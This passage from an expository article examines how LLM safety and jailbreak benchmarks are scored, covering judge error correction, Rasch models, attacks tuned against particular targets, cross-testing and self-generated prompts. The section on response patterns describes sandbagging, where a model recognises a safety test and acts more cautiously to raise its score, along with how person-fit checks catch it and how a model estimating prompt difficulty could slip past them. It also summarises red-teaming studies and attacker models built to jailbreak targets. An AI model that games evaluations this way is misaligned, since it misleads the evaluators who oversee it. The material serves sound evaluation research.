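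*GIM* (2026), a capability benchmark paper, tested the idea with five judges. Without the severity term, the choice of judge could change a model's estimated ability by up to 1.10 units. With the term included, scores from any one judge could place a new model within about 0.13 units, on average, of the whole panel's estimate. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, so comparing rankings alone would not have revealed the difference in severity.

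Using a single severity value for a judge means assuming that it is equally strict with every system. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic, and it fails in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, where the same judge is lenient towards one system and strict towards the other. Researchers could give each pair of judge and target its own severity, but the labels would then show only how the judges differ from one another. If every judge misreads a model's way of refusing, the labels look the same as if the model were less robust. A related problem is that judges from the same model family as the target may be biased.

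*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the many-facet model to labels of hate speech, treats poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept. By that reasoning, if a judge's severity changes from target to target, analysts should investigate why before adding terms to the model to accommodate the change.

### Correcting with human labels

Human labels on a sample of responses can reveal errors that all the judges share. Rearranging the formula for the expected ASR gives

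α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that researchers estimate both error rates from responses that people have also labelled. In the two-system example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the second, both of which equal the true rate of 0.5.

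Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves labelling, but it can widen a false gap between models. In the same example, the average TPR is 0.83 and the average FPR is 0.23. Correcting with these shared values gives rates of 0.38 and 0.62, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026) studied this failure with simulations and real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The divisor, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J and measures the judge's quality. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by J, so a poor judge makes it much larger. On biology questions from a capability benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In one comparison on those questions, using shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive.

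Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models, but warns that equal values are not enough to justify sharing error rates between them. In the two-system example, J is 0.60 for both systems, yet sharing the error rates makes the comparison worse. Testers should therefore compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

A second method, PPI++, uses human labels for each model and adjusts their average:

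corrected ASR = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of a model's responses and find 12% unsafe, while the judge labels 15% of the same 200 and 18% of the full test unsafe. With λ set to 1, the corrected ASR is 12% + (18% − 15%) = 15%. The method chooses λ to reduce chance error, so it gives little weight to a judge whose labels are nearly random. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable when the judge treated the two models differently, while the shared version of the Rogan–Gladen correction could do worse than no correction.

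Estimating a judge's TPR takes many human labels when unsafe responses are rare. If 3% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 300 contains about nine. A judge that catches eight of them could have a true TPR anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Labelling a larger share of the responses the judge flagged would help, provided people also label some of the unflagged ones and the analysis weights both groups correctly.

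These methods correct an average, but an IRT model is fitted to individual labels. One way to combine them is to give each target a floor of 1 − TPR and a ceiling of 1 − FPR, estimated from human labels, and then fit θ and b as usual. Judge errors that depend on the prompt would still distort the estimates of b unless people had labelled enough responses to each type of prompt.

### Random variation and repeated responses

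Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares the label from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B with the overall result from five runs. The two matched 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Using three runs instead of one at a temperature of 1 raised the match to 94.8%. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the runs being tested were among the five that determined the overall result.

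An IRT model already allows for random variation, since it predicts the probability of a safe response. Random variation alone therefore does not systematically favour one target, but it makes individual estimates less precise and can hide the structure of the data.

In the single-trait simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the first component's share of the variation rose from 24% with one response per prompt to 73% with ten. Averaging explains most of the improvement. If a single response is 24 parts signal and 76 parts noise, averaging ten responses leaves the signal unchanged and cuts the noise to 7.6 parts. The signal is then 24 parts out of 31.6, or 76%.

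For the same number of responses, testing more prompts can give a more precise safety score than repeating fewer prompts. If a model is safe 95% of the time on half the prompts in a large bank and 45% of the time on the rest, its true safety score is 70%. One response to each of 1,000 random prompts gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Ten responses to each of 100 random prompts gives about 2.8 points, because the smaller sample of prompts may contain too many easy or hard ones. Repetition is more useful for finding out how many traits a test measures, or how a model behaves on one important prompt.

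Setting the temperature to 0 makes results more repeatable but does not remove the problem. If a deployed model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time at its normal setting, a test at 0 may show a refusal every time. Hosted models can also vary at temperature 0. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested hosted models more than once, a typical model's labels changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts. Do-Not-Answer uses a stable classifier, while TruthfulQA's judge compares a text-similarity score with a threshold, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

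### Response patterns that do not fit

A model might also recognise a safety test and refuse more often than it would in ordinary use. Because the responses themselves are safe, even a perfect judge would label them safe. Researchers call such strategic behaviour during an evaluation sandbagging, a term they also use for deliberate underperformance on capability tests.

Person-fit statistics look for rows of labels that are improbable for a model of the estimated robustness. In exams, an unlikely mixture of right and wrong answers can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. One common statistic is

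l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

where l is the logarithm of the row's likelihood. A strongly negative value means that the row fits badly.

In the earlier example with three prompts of difficulty −1, 0 and 2, any model that is safe on exactly two prompts gets the same estimate, 0.42. Its l_z is 0.8 if it fails only the hardest prompt and −2.7 if it fails only the easiest.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on 196 HarmBench prompts. They gave models a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, which told them that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied in one of three ways:

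- to every prompt (uniform)
- only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest (targeted)
- only to prompts that contained a trigger phrase (triggered)

The researchers also used three wordings of the instruction. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a threshold that also flags 10% of the 171 models in ordinary use.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit | Typical rise in estimated robustness |
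|---|---|---|
| Weakest type of harm | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Every prompt | 35% | 1.69 |

For the two selective forms, the share flagged was between 80% and 100% for every wording. Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs, and 10 detections out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

Person-fit works best where θ is least distorted. A model that is cautious only on its weakest subject has an odd response pattern, but its overall estimate barely changes. Detecting this caution still matters because the model's worst weakness would otherwise stay hidden. A model that is cautious on every prompt looks like an ordinary model with higher robustness. Its estimated θ typically rises by 1.69, which is more than the gap between A and B, and the largest rise was 3.94.

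### Comparing a model with its earlier results

To detect uniform caution, the researchers compared each model's robustness on a 40-prompt test with an earlier estimate for the same model. They flagged any change larger than the smallest one that such a short test could reliably detect. This ability-shift test caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of the cases of each of the three forms.

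The comparison needs an earlier estimate made when the model behaved normally. If the model was already cautious at that time, its robustness will not appear to change. New safety training can also raise robustness legitimately, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name. One hosted model in the study gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts after two months, compared with an expected 2.0% from ordinary variation. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the cause may be a change in the model, a faulty judge or DIF.

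The false-alarm rate also limits how strongly a flag indicates selective caution. Suppose five models in a group of 100 are selectively cautious and person-fit flags all five. It would also flag about ten of the 95 that behave normally, so about two thirds of the flagged models would be false alarms.

The models in these experiments followed a written instruction to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not study models trained to evade the tests, and they say such models could be harder to catch. A model able to estimate each prompt's difficulty could keep failing some of the hardest prompts while refusing more of the others. Its pattern of results would then look normal, and its robustness estimate would be higher.

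## Prompts written or selected against particular models

An IRT model assigns each prompt a single difficulty for all target models. This is reasonable when the prompt's author had no particular model in mind, but not when an attacker tries many versions of a request on model A and keeps one that works. Part of that prompt's effect may come from quirks that only A has, so another model with exactly A's robustness would probably respond to it safely more often. The prompt therefore shows differential item functioning (DIF), with A as the only member of the disadvantaged group.

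A model's score on tuned prompts therefore depends on whether the attacker tuned them on that model (a direct attack) or on another model (a transfer attack).

### A term for the writer

When each writer produces many prompts, researchers can give the writer a strength, φ, in place of a separate difficulty for every prompt:

P(safe) = σ(θ_target − φ_writer)

A writer's strength is the typical difficulty of its prompts. Against a writer of strength 1, model A (robustness 1) has a 50% chance of responding safely and model B (robustness 2) has a 73% chance. If several models answer each prompt, researchers can add a term for how much harder or easier that prompt is than the writer's typical prompt.

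Tuning needs a further term, κ, which applies only when the writer tuned the prompts on the target being scored:

log-odds of a safe response = θ_target − φ_writer − κ

The table shows the chances of a safe response when φ and κ are both 1.

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on neither model | 50% | 73% |
| Tuned on A | 27% | 73% |
| Tuned on B | 50% | 50% |

The true gap between A and B is 1 in log-odds, but it appears to be 2 on the prompts tuned on A and 0 on those tuned on B. Testing each model on the prompts tuned on it, 27% against 50%, gives the right gap, but only because tuning added the same difficulty for both models. If the attacker had spent longer on B, κ would be larger for B and the gap would look too small.

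Researchers who have both sets of tuned prompts can solve for the gap and κ. The gap plus κ is 2 on the prompts tuned on A, and the gap minus κ is 0 on those tuned on B, so both equal 1. This again assumes that κ is the same for both models. With prompts tuned on neither model, researchers can measure the gap directly, without that assumption. They can estimate φ only if writers have tested several targets, because a model's scores on only the prompts it wrote itself give just the difference between θ and φ.

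### The capability gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker's strength depends on its general ability. They used 22 open-weight language models as attackers, first removing the models' safety training so that a refusal to take part would not look like weakness. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

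They tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs with four published attack methods, using the first 50 requests in HarmBench and up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, they kept the highest attack success rate among the four methods.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted each score to log-odds. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to this gap. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. Leaving out the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which fitted poorly, the median line was

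log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

According to this line, an attacker with the same MMLU-Pro score as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker that improves from 40% to 60% on MMLU-Pro gains 1.4 units of strength, more than the distance between A and B.

For a single target, the target's MMLU-Pro score is constant, so the attacker's score alone would fit the results as well as the gap does. The separate curves therefore show that more capable models are stronger attackers, but not that more capable targets are more robust. Comparisons between targets support the second claim. The highest ASR against each target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly above that. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results of closed reasoning models that the researchers had left out of the fit.

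Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily in general, and that Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks like those in the study. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Stronger attack methods made the curve steeper as well as shifting it, so the advantage of one method over another varied with the capability gap and couldn't be captured by a single strength for each method. Using a more capable judge to rank an attacker's drafts raised the ASR when only the top-ranked prompt counted, but made little difference when all 25 attempts counted. The "writer" in the formula is therefore the whole procedure, including the method, the number of attempts and the selection of drafts.

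### Why a fixed attacker's success can fall

Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast the success of a human attacker, assuming the attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The table applies their line to targets of increasing capability.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR for the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

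If the pattern continues, an attacker who never improves will succeed less often as targets become more capable. The exact percentages are unreliable because an exam score is only a rough guide to how well a person can attack a model. In the study, attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with the science and engineering parts. People also learn from one success and apply it to other requests, which the four methods do not capture well.

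Even if the forecast proves correct, the fall would not necessarily show that newer models are more robust in general. The attacker writes new prompts for each target, so their difficulty can change even if the attacker stays the same. Suppose its success rate falls from 50% against an old model to 12% against a new one. Robustness may have risen from 1 to 3 while the prompts stayed at difficulty 1, or robustness may have stayed at 1 while prompt difficulty fell to −1, perhaps because the attacker's methods relied on how older models behaved.

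Both cases produce the same two success rates, but researchers can tell the cases apart by giving the new prompts to the old model. If the prompts have become easier, the old model should also respond safely to 88% of them. If they are as difficult as before, it should respond safely to about half, or more if the attacker tuned them on the new model.

Training a model against published attack methods could also lower a fixed attacker's success without protecting the model against other methods. The new prompts would then be easy only for the new model, so testers could not detect the problem from the old model's results. They would need an attacker that uses methods the developer did not train against.

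A real rise in robustness can leave users no safer if attackers improve as quickly. If θ and φ both rise by 2, the attack success rate (ASR) does not change. If a deployed model stays the same while attackers improve, its ASR goes up. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

### A benchmark made from past failures

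Building a benchmark from prompts that a model failed can put that model at a disadvantage, much as tuning the prompts against it would. Suppose a model responds safely half the time to each of 1,000 equally difficult prompts. Its developer tests it once on each prompt, records about 500 failures and turns those 500 prompts into a benchmark. The model's recorded score on the benchmark is 0% because the developer kept only the prompts it failed. An identical new model would score about 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which would look like a large improvement.

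Retesting the old model would make the comparison fair in this example, because its failures were pure chance and it would also score about 50% the second time. Real failures come from both chance and lasting weaknesses. Suppose instead that the old model is safe 90% of the time on 500 of the prompts and 30% of the time on the other 500, for an average of 60%. In one test it fails about 50 of the easier prompts and 350 of the harder ones, and these 400 prompts become the benchmark. The table shows how both models would score if the new one is also safe 60% of the time on average but has weak spots unrelated to the old model's.

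| Model | All 1,000 prompts | Benchmark of 400 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, recorded failures | 60% | 0% |
| Old model, retested | 60% | 37.5% |
| New model | 60% | 60% |

Retesting removes the part of the difference due to chance, but the new model still looks better by 22.5 points. That is 0.9 in log-odds, nearly the difference between A and B.

A fresh random sample of prompts from the same source avoids the bias, provided that neither model's failures influenced the choice. Evaluators can also give both models the full 1,000 prompts, put every prompt that either model failed into the benchmark, and retest both. This selection treats the two models equally, though it may still be unfair to a third.

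Choosing items that models fail is an established way to make tests harder. Stanford AIMS Lab describes adversarial filtering, which picks items that are difficult for a particular model. This method is useful for finding weaknesses to fix, but the resulting test set is a poor basis for comparing that model with its successor.

### System cards that use earlier models' failures

OpenAI builds some of its safety tests this way. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. It planned to replace the set with Production Benchmarks, a harder collection of conversations that represent real use.

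OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, describes these tests as "built around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. In the earlier card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gave the same warning about how it chose the prompts.

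These warnings mainly concern how often failures happen in real use, not how much the selection favours a new model over an old one. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models. If it reran the tests on those versions, this should remove most of the bias from chance, but weaknesses that persist in the older models would still count against them. The size of the remaining bias depends on which models' failures OpenAI used, and OpenAI describes those models only as "existing models".

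OpenAI's tests of factual errors have a similar problem, as one of them uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5*, commenting on an earlier release, that such a test should in theory give any new model a small edge.

The August card allows a rough check, because OpenAI also tested factual accuracy on conversations that users had not flagged. If selection explained most of the improvement, the error rate should have fallen much more on the flagged conversations. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on both sets, and GPT-5.6 Luna roughly 30% fewer. The selection effect therefore seems small here, although the result may not apply to safety prompts.

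OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are therefore expected. In the notation above, κ may apply to the older models but not to Astra, in which case the difference in refusal rates overstates the gain in robustness by an unknown amount.

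Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's prompts. It doesn't remove Astra's advantage over older models, because that advantage comes from which models the attackers practised on. OpenAI could estimate the advantage by having the same attackers write a set of prompts against Astra and testing all three models on it.

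To make its test prompts harder, Anthropic generated new requests and rewrote the harmful ones so that their intent was less explicit, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.18% of these, compared with 99.11% of the original English set, so the rewriting added almost no difficulty for this model.

The rewritten harmless requests, which had elaborate justifications, affected models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, up from 0.04% on the original English set, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%, down from 0.37%. Anthropic says Sonnet treated detailed justifications as suspicious. The rewritten set left out the subject of explosives, but that could not explain why Sonnet refused more often. Prompts can therefore be much harder for one model than for another even when the writer did not select them from that model's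 failures.

### Selecting on models that are not scored

The comparison is biased in favour of the new model because the old model is scored on prompts that were selected using its own failures. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) instead selects prompts using one group of models and scores a different group.

One benchmark was built by running existing attack methods on four small open models, the development models, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The resulting large pool of prompts was ranked by how many development models each prompt worked on, and the top 500 became the benchmark. The scored models played no part in the selection, so chance successes on the development models could not lower the scored models' scores.

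The table uses ten held-out models, which form 45 pairs, to compare ways of choosing prompts. Two models count as distinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals of their ASRs do not overlap.

| Prompts | Average ASR | Distinguishable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |
| Most successful for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |
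| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |

Selection made the benchmark much harder for models that the attackers had never seen, so many of the prompts exploit weaknesses that models share. But the hardest benchmark was the worst for distinguishing between models, because most of its prompts worked on most models. Randomly chosen prompts, with an average attack success rate (ASR) close to 50%, were the best for this purpose, as Fisher information would predict.

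The researchers also checked whether the benchmark was biased towards the model families used to develop it. They removed one family at a time, rebuilt the benchmark and checked the scores of held-out models from that family.

| Family removed | Held-out relative | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
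| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias. All four rates did fall, by up to 0.24 in log-odds, as would be expected if there were bias. However, they also found that using fewer development models makes the benchmark less effective in general, so the rates of unrelated models may have fallen too. Comparing the fall for relatives with the fall for unrelated models would settle the question. Either way, the effect is small compared with the differences between these models.

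The rankings were also fairly stable, with only four of the 45 pairs changing order when the researchers built a new benchmark without any of the original prompts. In a separate check on multi-turn prompts, one attack worked about as well on other development models as on the model it had used, which suggests a κ close to zero for that attack. These results come from four development models of similar size, so they may not hold for attacks tuned much more intensively on a single target.

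### Rating players, models and phrases together

People who attack models freely choose different approaches and differ in skill. Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform* describes RedTeam Arena, where thousands of people have played a game called Bad Words. Each player tries to get a model to output a particular word it would normally avoid.

A player's success depends on the player, the model and the phrase. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the platform, gives each of them a rating. In the notation used here, its model is

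log-odds of a safe response = θ_model + w_phrase − φ_player

where w is how hard the phrase is to elicit. The player faces the model and the phrase together, so LMSYS describes each game as one against two. With 20 models and 50 phrases, treating every combination as a separate opponent would require 1,000 ratings. Adding a model rating to a phrase rating requires only 70, so the platform needs far fewer games to estimate them.

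The platform updates its ratings after each game, as in chess. If the player had a predicted 50% chance of winning and won, an update rate of 0.1 would raise the player's rating by 0.05 and lower those of the model and the phrase by 0.05 each. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that ratings updated this way do not settle on the true values, while ratings fitted to all the games at once do, if true values exist. Updating after each game does make it easier to track players whose skill is changing.

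This is the writer-strength model applied to adaptive human attackers. Attracting skilled players does not unfairly lower a model's rating, as long as those players also play against other models. However, the ratings have no equivalent of κ, so if many players have practised a trick that works only on one model, the trick's whole effect lowers that model's robustness rating.

### Adaptive tests and fixed prompts

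An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the target's behaviour, as a real attacker would, so it can find a weakness that a fixed set of prompts misses. A model might respond safely to 99 of 100 fixed prompts and still have one gap that an attacker could find and exploit repeatedly. Fixed prompts also become less useful as developers train against them.

However, an adaptive score depends heavily on the attacker. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues argue that attacks run separately on each model use inconsistent amounts of computation, and that small changes in the setup can greatly change the results. A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, takes much less computation to run and lets other researchers repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues still regard a fixed set as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement.

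Developers also run adaptive tests in different ways. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* contrasts OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, which reports campaigns of up to 200 attempts, and warns that both companies' figures are incomplete. Adaptive results can also be unstable within one company. In the August card, OpenAI called its multi-turn results "directional rather than definitive" and expected more variation at large numbers of attempts, because both the model and the grader must avoid mistakes on every attempt.

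The Astra card includes both fixed and adaptive tests. For the adaptive test, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts grows. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Because these attackers could adjust to Astra itself, this result is better evidence of a real gain than the result on fixed prompts written against older models.

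A combined report would give models A and B scores of 50% and 73% on fixed prompts tuned on neither model, and 27% and 50% on prompts that an attacker tuned on each model. The fixed scores support the comparison between the models, and the adaptive scores show how each model does against an attacker targeting it. Readers would also need to know which models were used to select the fixed prompts, and whether the adaptive attacker had the same methods and number of attempts for both models.

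Testers can get more from the adaptive test by saving the successful prompts and running them on every other target. They should also rerun them on the original target, since some will have succeeded by chance. If a prompt still works on its original target but rarely on others, it has exposed a weakness specific to that model. The developer should fix that weakness, but it is little evidence of how hard the prompt is in general. Prompts that work on many models are candidates for the next fixed set.

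## Why self-generated prompts cannot separate the two

The most convenient way to get test prompts is often to generate them with the model being tested. A developer asks the model for a few thousand harmful requests, sends them back to it in new conversations and counts the safe responses. If every developer did this, each model would be scored only on its own prompts. Those scores could not show which model is more robust, however many prompts each model generated.

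### One result for two unknowns

Each system i now has both a robustness, θ_i, and a strength as a writer, φ_i. The writer-strength formula gives the result of a self-test as

log-odds of a safe response = θ_i − φ_i

Raising both values by the same amount changes nothing.

Suppose that model A wrote the easy set E and model B wrote the hard set H, so A's strength is −1 and B's is 2. In self-tests, A scores 88% and B scores 50%. A looks safer by 2 in log-odds, which is the difference in robustness minus the difference in writing strength:

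(θ_A − θ_B) − (φ_A − φ_B) = (1 − 2) − (−1 − 2) = 2

A is less robust by 1, but its prompts are easier by 3. Someone who sees only the two scores can calculate the net difference of 2, but not how much of it comes from robustness and how much from prompt difficulty.

A larger test would only measure each system's total score more precisely. Sending each prompt hundreds of times would show which of A's prompts are hardest for A, but we could still add any constant to both A's robustness and the difficulty of all its prompts without changing the expected scores. Adding more systems doesn't help either, because N systems give N scores but 2N unknowns, a robustness and an average prompt difficulty for each system. We can set one unknown freely to fix the zero of the scale, but that still leaves N − 1 more unknowns than scores. For ten systems that each test themselves, all 3,628,800 possible rankings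 by robustness fit the scores perfectly.

A fitting program may still output a ranking. If it assumes that robustness and strength follow the same bell curve centered on 0, it splits each result evenly between them. It then estimates a robustness of 1 and a strength of −1 for A, and 0 for both for B. The resulting ranking repeats the order of the self-test scores, putting A ahead by 1 unit when B is actually ahead by 1.

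The same problem affects a developer that tracks its own models over time. If each new version is 1 unit more robust and writes prompts that are 1 unit harder, the self-test score never changes. If prompt difficulty rises faster than robustness, the score falls even though the models are becoming more robust.

### The cross-testing matrix

A tester can compare models A and B by also giving each one the other's prompts. The results form a cross-testing matrix, with the self-tests on the diagonal.

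| Target | A's prompts (set E) | B's prompts (set H) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | 95% | 50% |

B does better than A on both sets, which reverses the ranking from the self-tests. One extra result would have been enough, because A's 27% and B's 50% on the same prompts already give a log-odds gap of 1. The fourth result checks the formula, which predicts the same gap in both columns.

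The two swapped results alone would not be enough to separate robustness from prompt difficulty. B's log-odds on A's prompts are 3 and A's on B's prompts are −1. The difference of 4 is B's lead in robustness plus its lead in writing hard prompts. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest from 1535, in which the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's and Fior solved none of his. The result does not show whether Tartaglia was better at solving problems or had set much harder ones.

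### When a system's own prompts suit it

A system may also find its own prompts easier or harder than an equally robust system would. The self-effect, s, describes this and applies only on the diagonal:

log-odds in a self-test = θ_i − φ_i + s_i

A system's own prompts are easier for it when s is positive and harder when s is negative. The tuning term κ likewise made prompts harder for the target when an attacker had tuned them on it.

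If s is 1 for both models, the matrix becomes:

| Target | A's prompts | B's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 27% |
| Model B | 95% | 73% |

The models now tie on A's prompts, and B leads by 2 in log-odds on B's. Each model has gained 1 on its own prompts, so the average of the two gaps is still B's true lead of 1, and half the difference between the gaps is s, also 1. Two systems are therefore enough to estimate a self-effect if it is the same for both.

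If each model can have its own self-effect, there are five unknowns and only four results. All of the following fit the matrix exactly:

| A's self-effect | B's self-effect | B's lead in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 |

Prompts from a third model, M, can separate robustness from prompt difficulty. Suppose A scores 50% on M's prompts and B scores 73%. Neither model wrote these prompts, so B's lead in robustness is 1 in log-odds, and both self-effects must be 1. Estimating M's self-effect too requires M to answer all three sets of prompts. The six scores on other models' prompts then determine every model's robustness and prompt strength, with one score left over as a check. Each model's score on its own prompts then gives its self-effect.

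Self-effects take a lot of data to estimate. With 100 equally difficult prompts from each writer, the estimate of A's self-effect in this example has a standard error of about 0.7, so a value of 1 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 850 prompts from each writer. The calculation also assumes that M's prompts do not favour A or B. If M is closely related to A, its prompts may suit A almost as well as A's own do.

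If every system has its own self-effect, s, then s can account for any self-test result, so the self-tests contain no information about robustness. An analyst who only wants to compare robustness can leave them out.

Xu and Jin's team ran a mathematics contest between 19 language models. Each model wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. GPT-5.4, one of the 19, checked the problems that at least one solver had failed, and the researchers excluded 11 as invalid. They fitted a Rasch model to the remaining 10,062 attempts, fixing one language model's solving ability to set the scale. A language model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems.

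GPT-5.4 was the best solver, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was second, about 0.3 units behind (both with high reasoning effort). As an author, Gemini was ahead of GPT-5.4 by about 0.9 units. Subtracting each model's author rating from its solver rating gives a rough idea of how a contest based on self-tests would have ended without self-effects. Gemini would have fallen from second place to about thirteenth because it wrote the hardest problems. Grok 4.20, seventh as a solver, would have come first because its problems were among the easiest.

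The closest equivalent in safety is Panfilov and colleagues' test of more than 600 attacker–target pairs. The attackers had lost their safety training, however, so even pairing a model with its own unlocked copy was not a self-test.

### An early self-test

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model both to write test questions and to answer them. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the half a million questions, after the researchers asked it to continue a list of questions to ask someone. A classifier, a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%).

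Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so the 3.7% mostly reflects the chatbot's behaviour in polite small talk. The researchers then trained the writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of replies were offensive.

The chatbot was the same in both tests, so its robustness had not changed. The new questions were about 2.9 units harder, almost the whole gap between sets E and H. They were also much less varied, and 78% contained the word "invisible", typically in a question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The higher rate therefore came largely from one weakness that the writer had learned to exploit repeatedly.

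### Which way a self-test errs

A weak writer raises the self-test score because its prompts are easy. Panfilov and colleagues measured this part of the effect and found that less capable attackers succeed less often. The writing procedure also matters. When Xu and colleagues had their four strongest writers produce problems in a single step, solvers got 5.1% wrong. When the same writers first planned the task and then made their problems harder, solvers got 25.0% wrong, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds. Two developers with identical models could therefore get very different self-test scores if they used different writing procedures.

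Safety training can make a model write milder prompts, and Panfilov and colleagues note that safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red-teaming. Such a model's self-test score rises both because the model is more robust and because its prompts are easier. Suppose safety training raises B's robustness from 2 to 3 and lowers its writing strength from 2 to 1. Its score then rises from 50% to 73% on the old set H, and from 50% to 88% on its own prompts. The refusals are well documented, but their effect on self-test scores is an inference.

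A model may also do better on prompts in its own style. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured such an advantage on mathematics and language questions, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found one in translation. The effect of familiarity on a safety test is less clear. It could raise the score by helping the model recognise a disguised harmful request, or lower it by helping the model understand the request well enough to carry it out.

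Self-knowledge could have the opposite effect. Perez and colleagues expect a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find when writing tests. In one of their examples, the test-writing model asked for a specific organisation's email address, which the chatbot had memorised. This shows that overlap can happen, but not how often. A model could also miss the same problems in both roles, since if it does not recognise a subject as harmful, it may neither refuse requests about it nor write tests about it.

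| What affects the prompts | Self-test score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak writer | higher | measured |
| Reluctance to write harsh prompts | higher | refusals documented, effect on scores argued |
| Familiar style | higher | measured outside safety, argued for safety |
| Shared blind spots | higher | argued |
| Knowledge of its own weaknesses | lower | argued |
| Training or search against the target | lower | measured |

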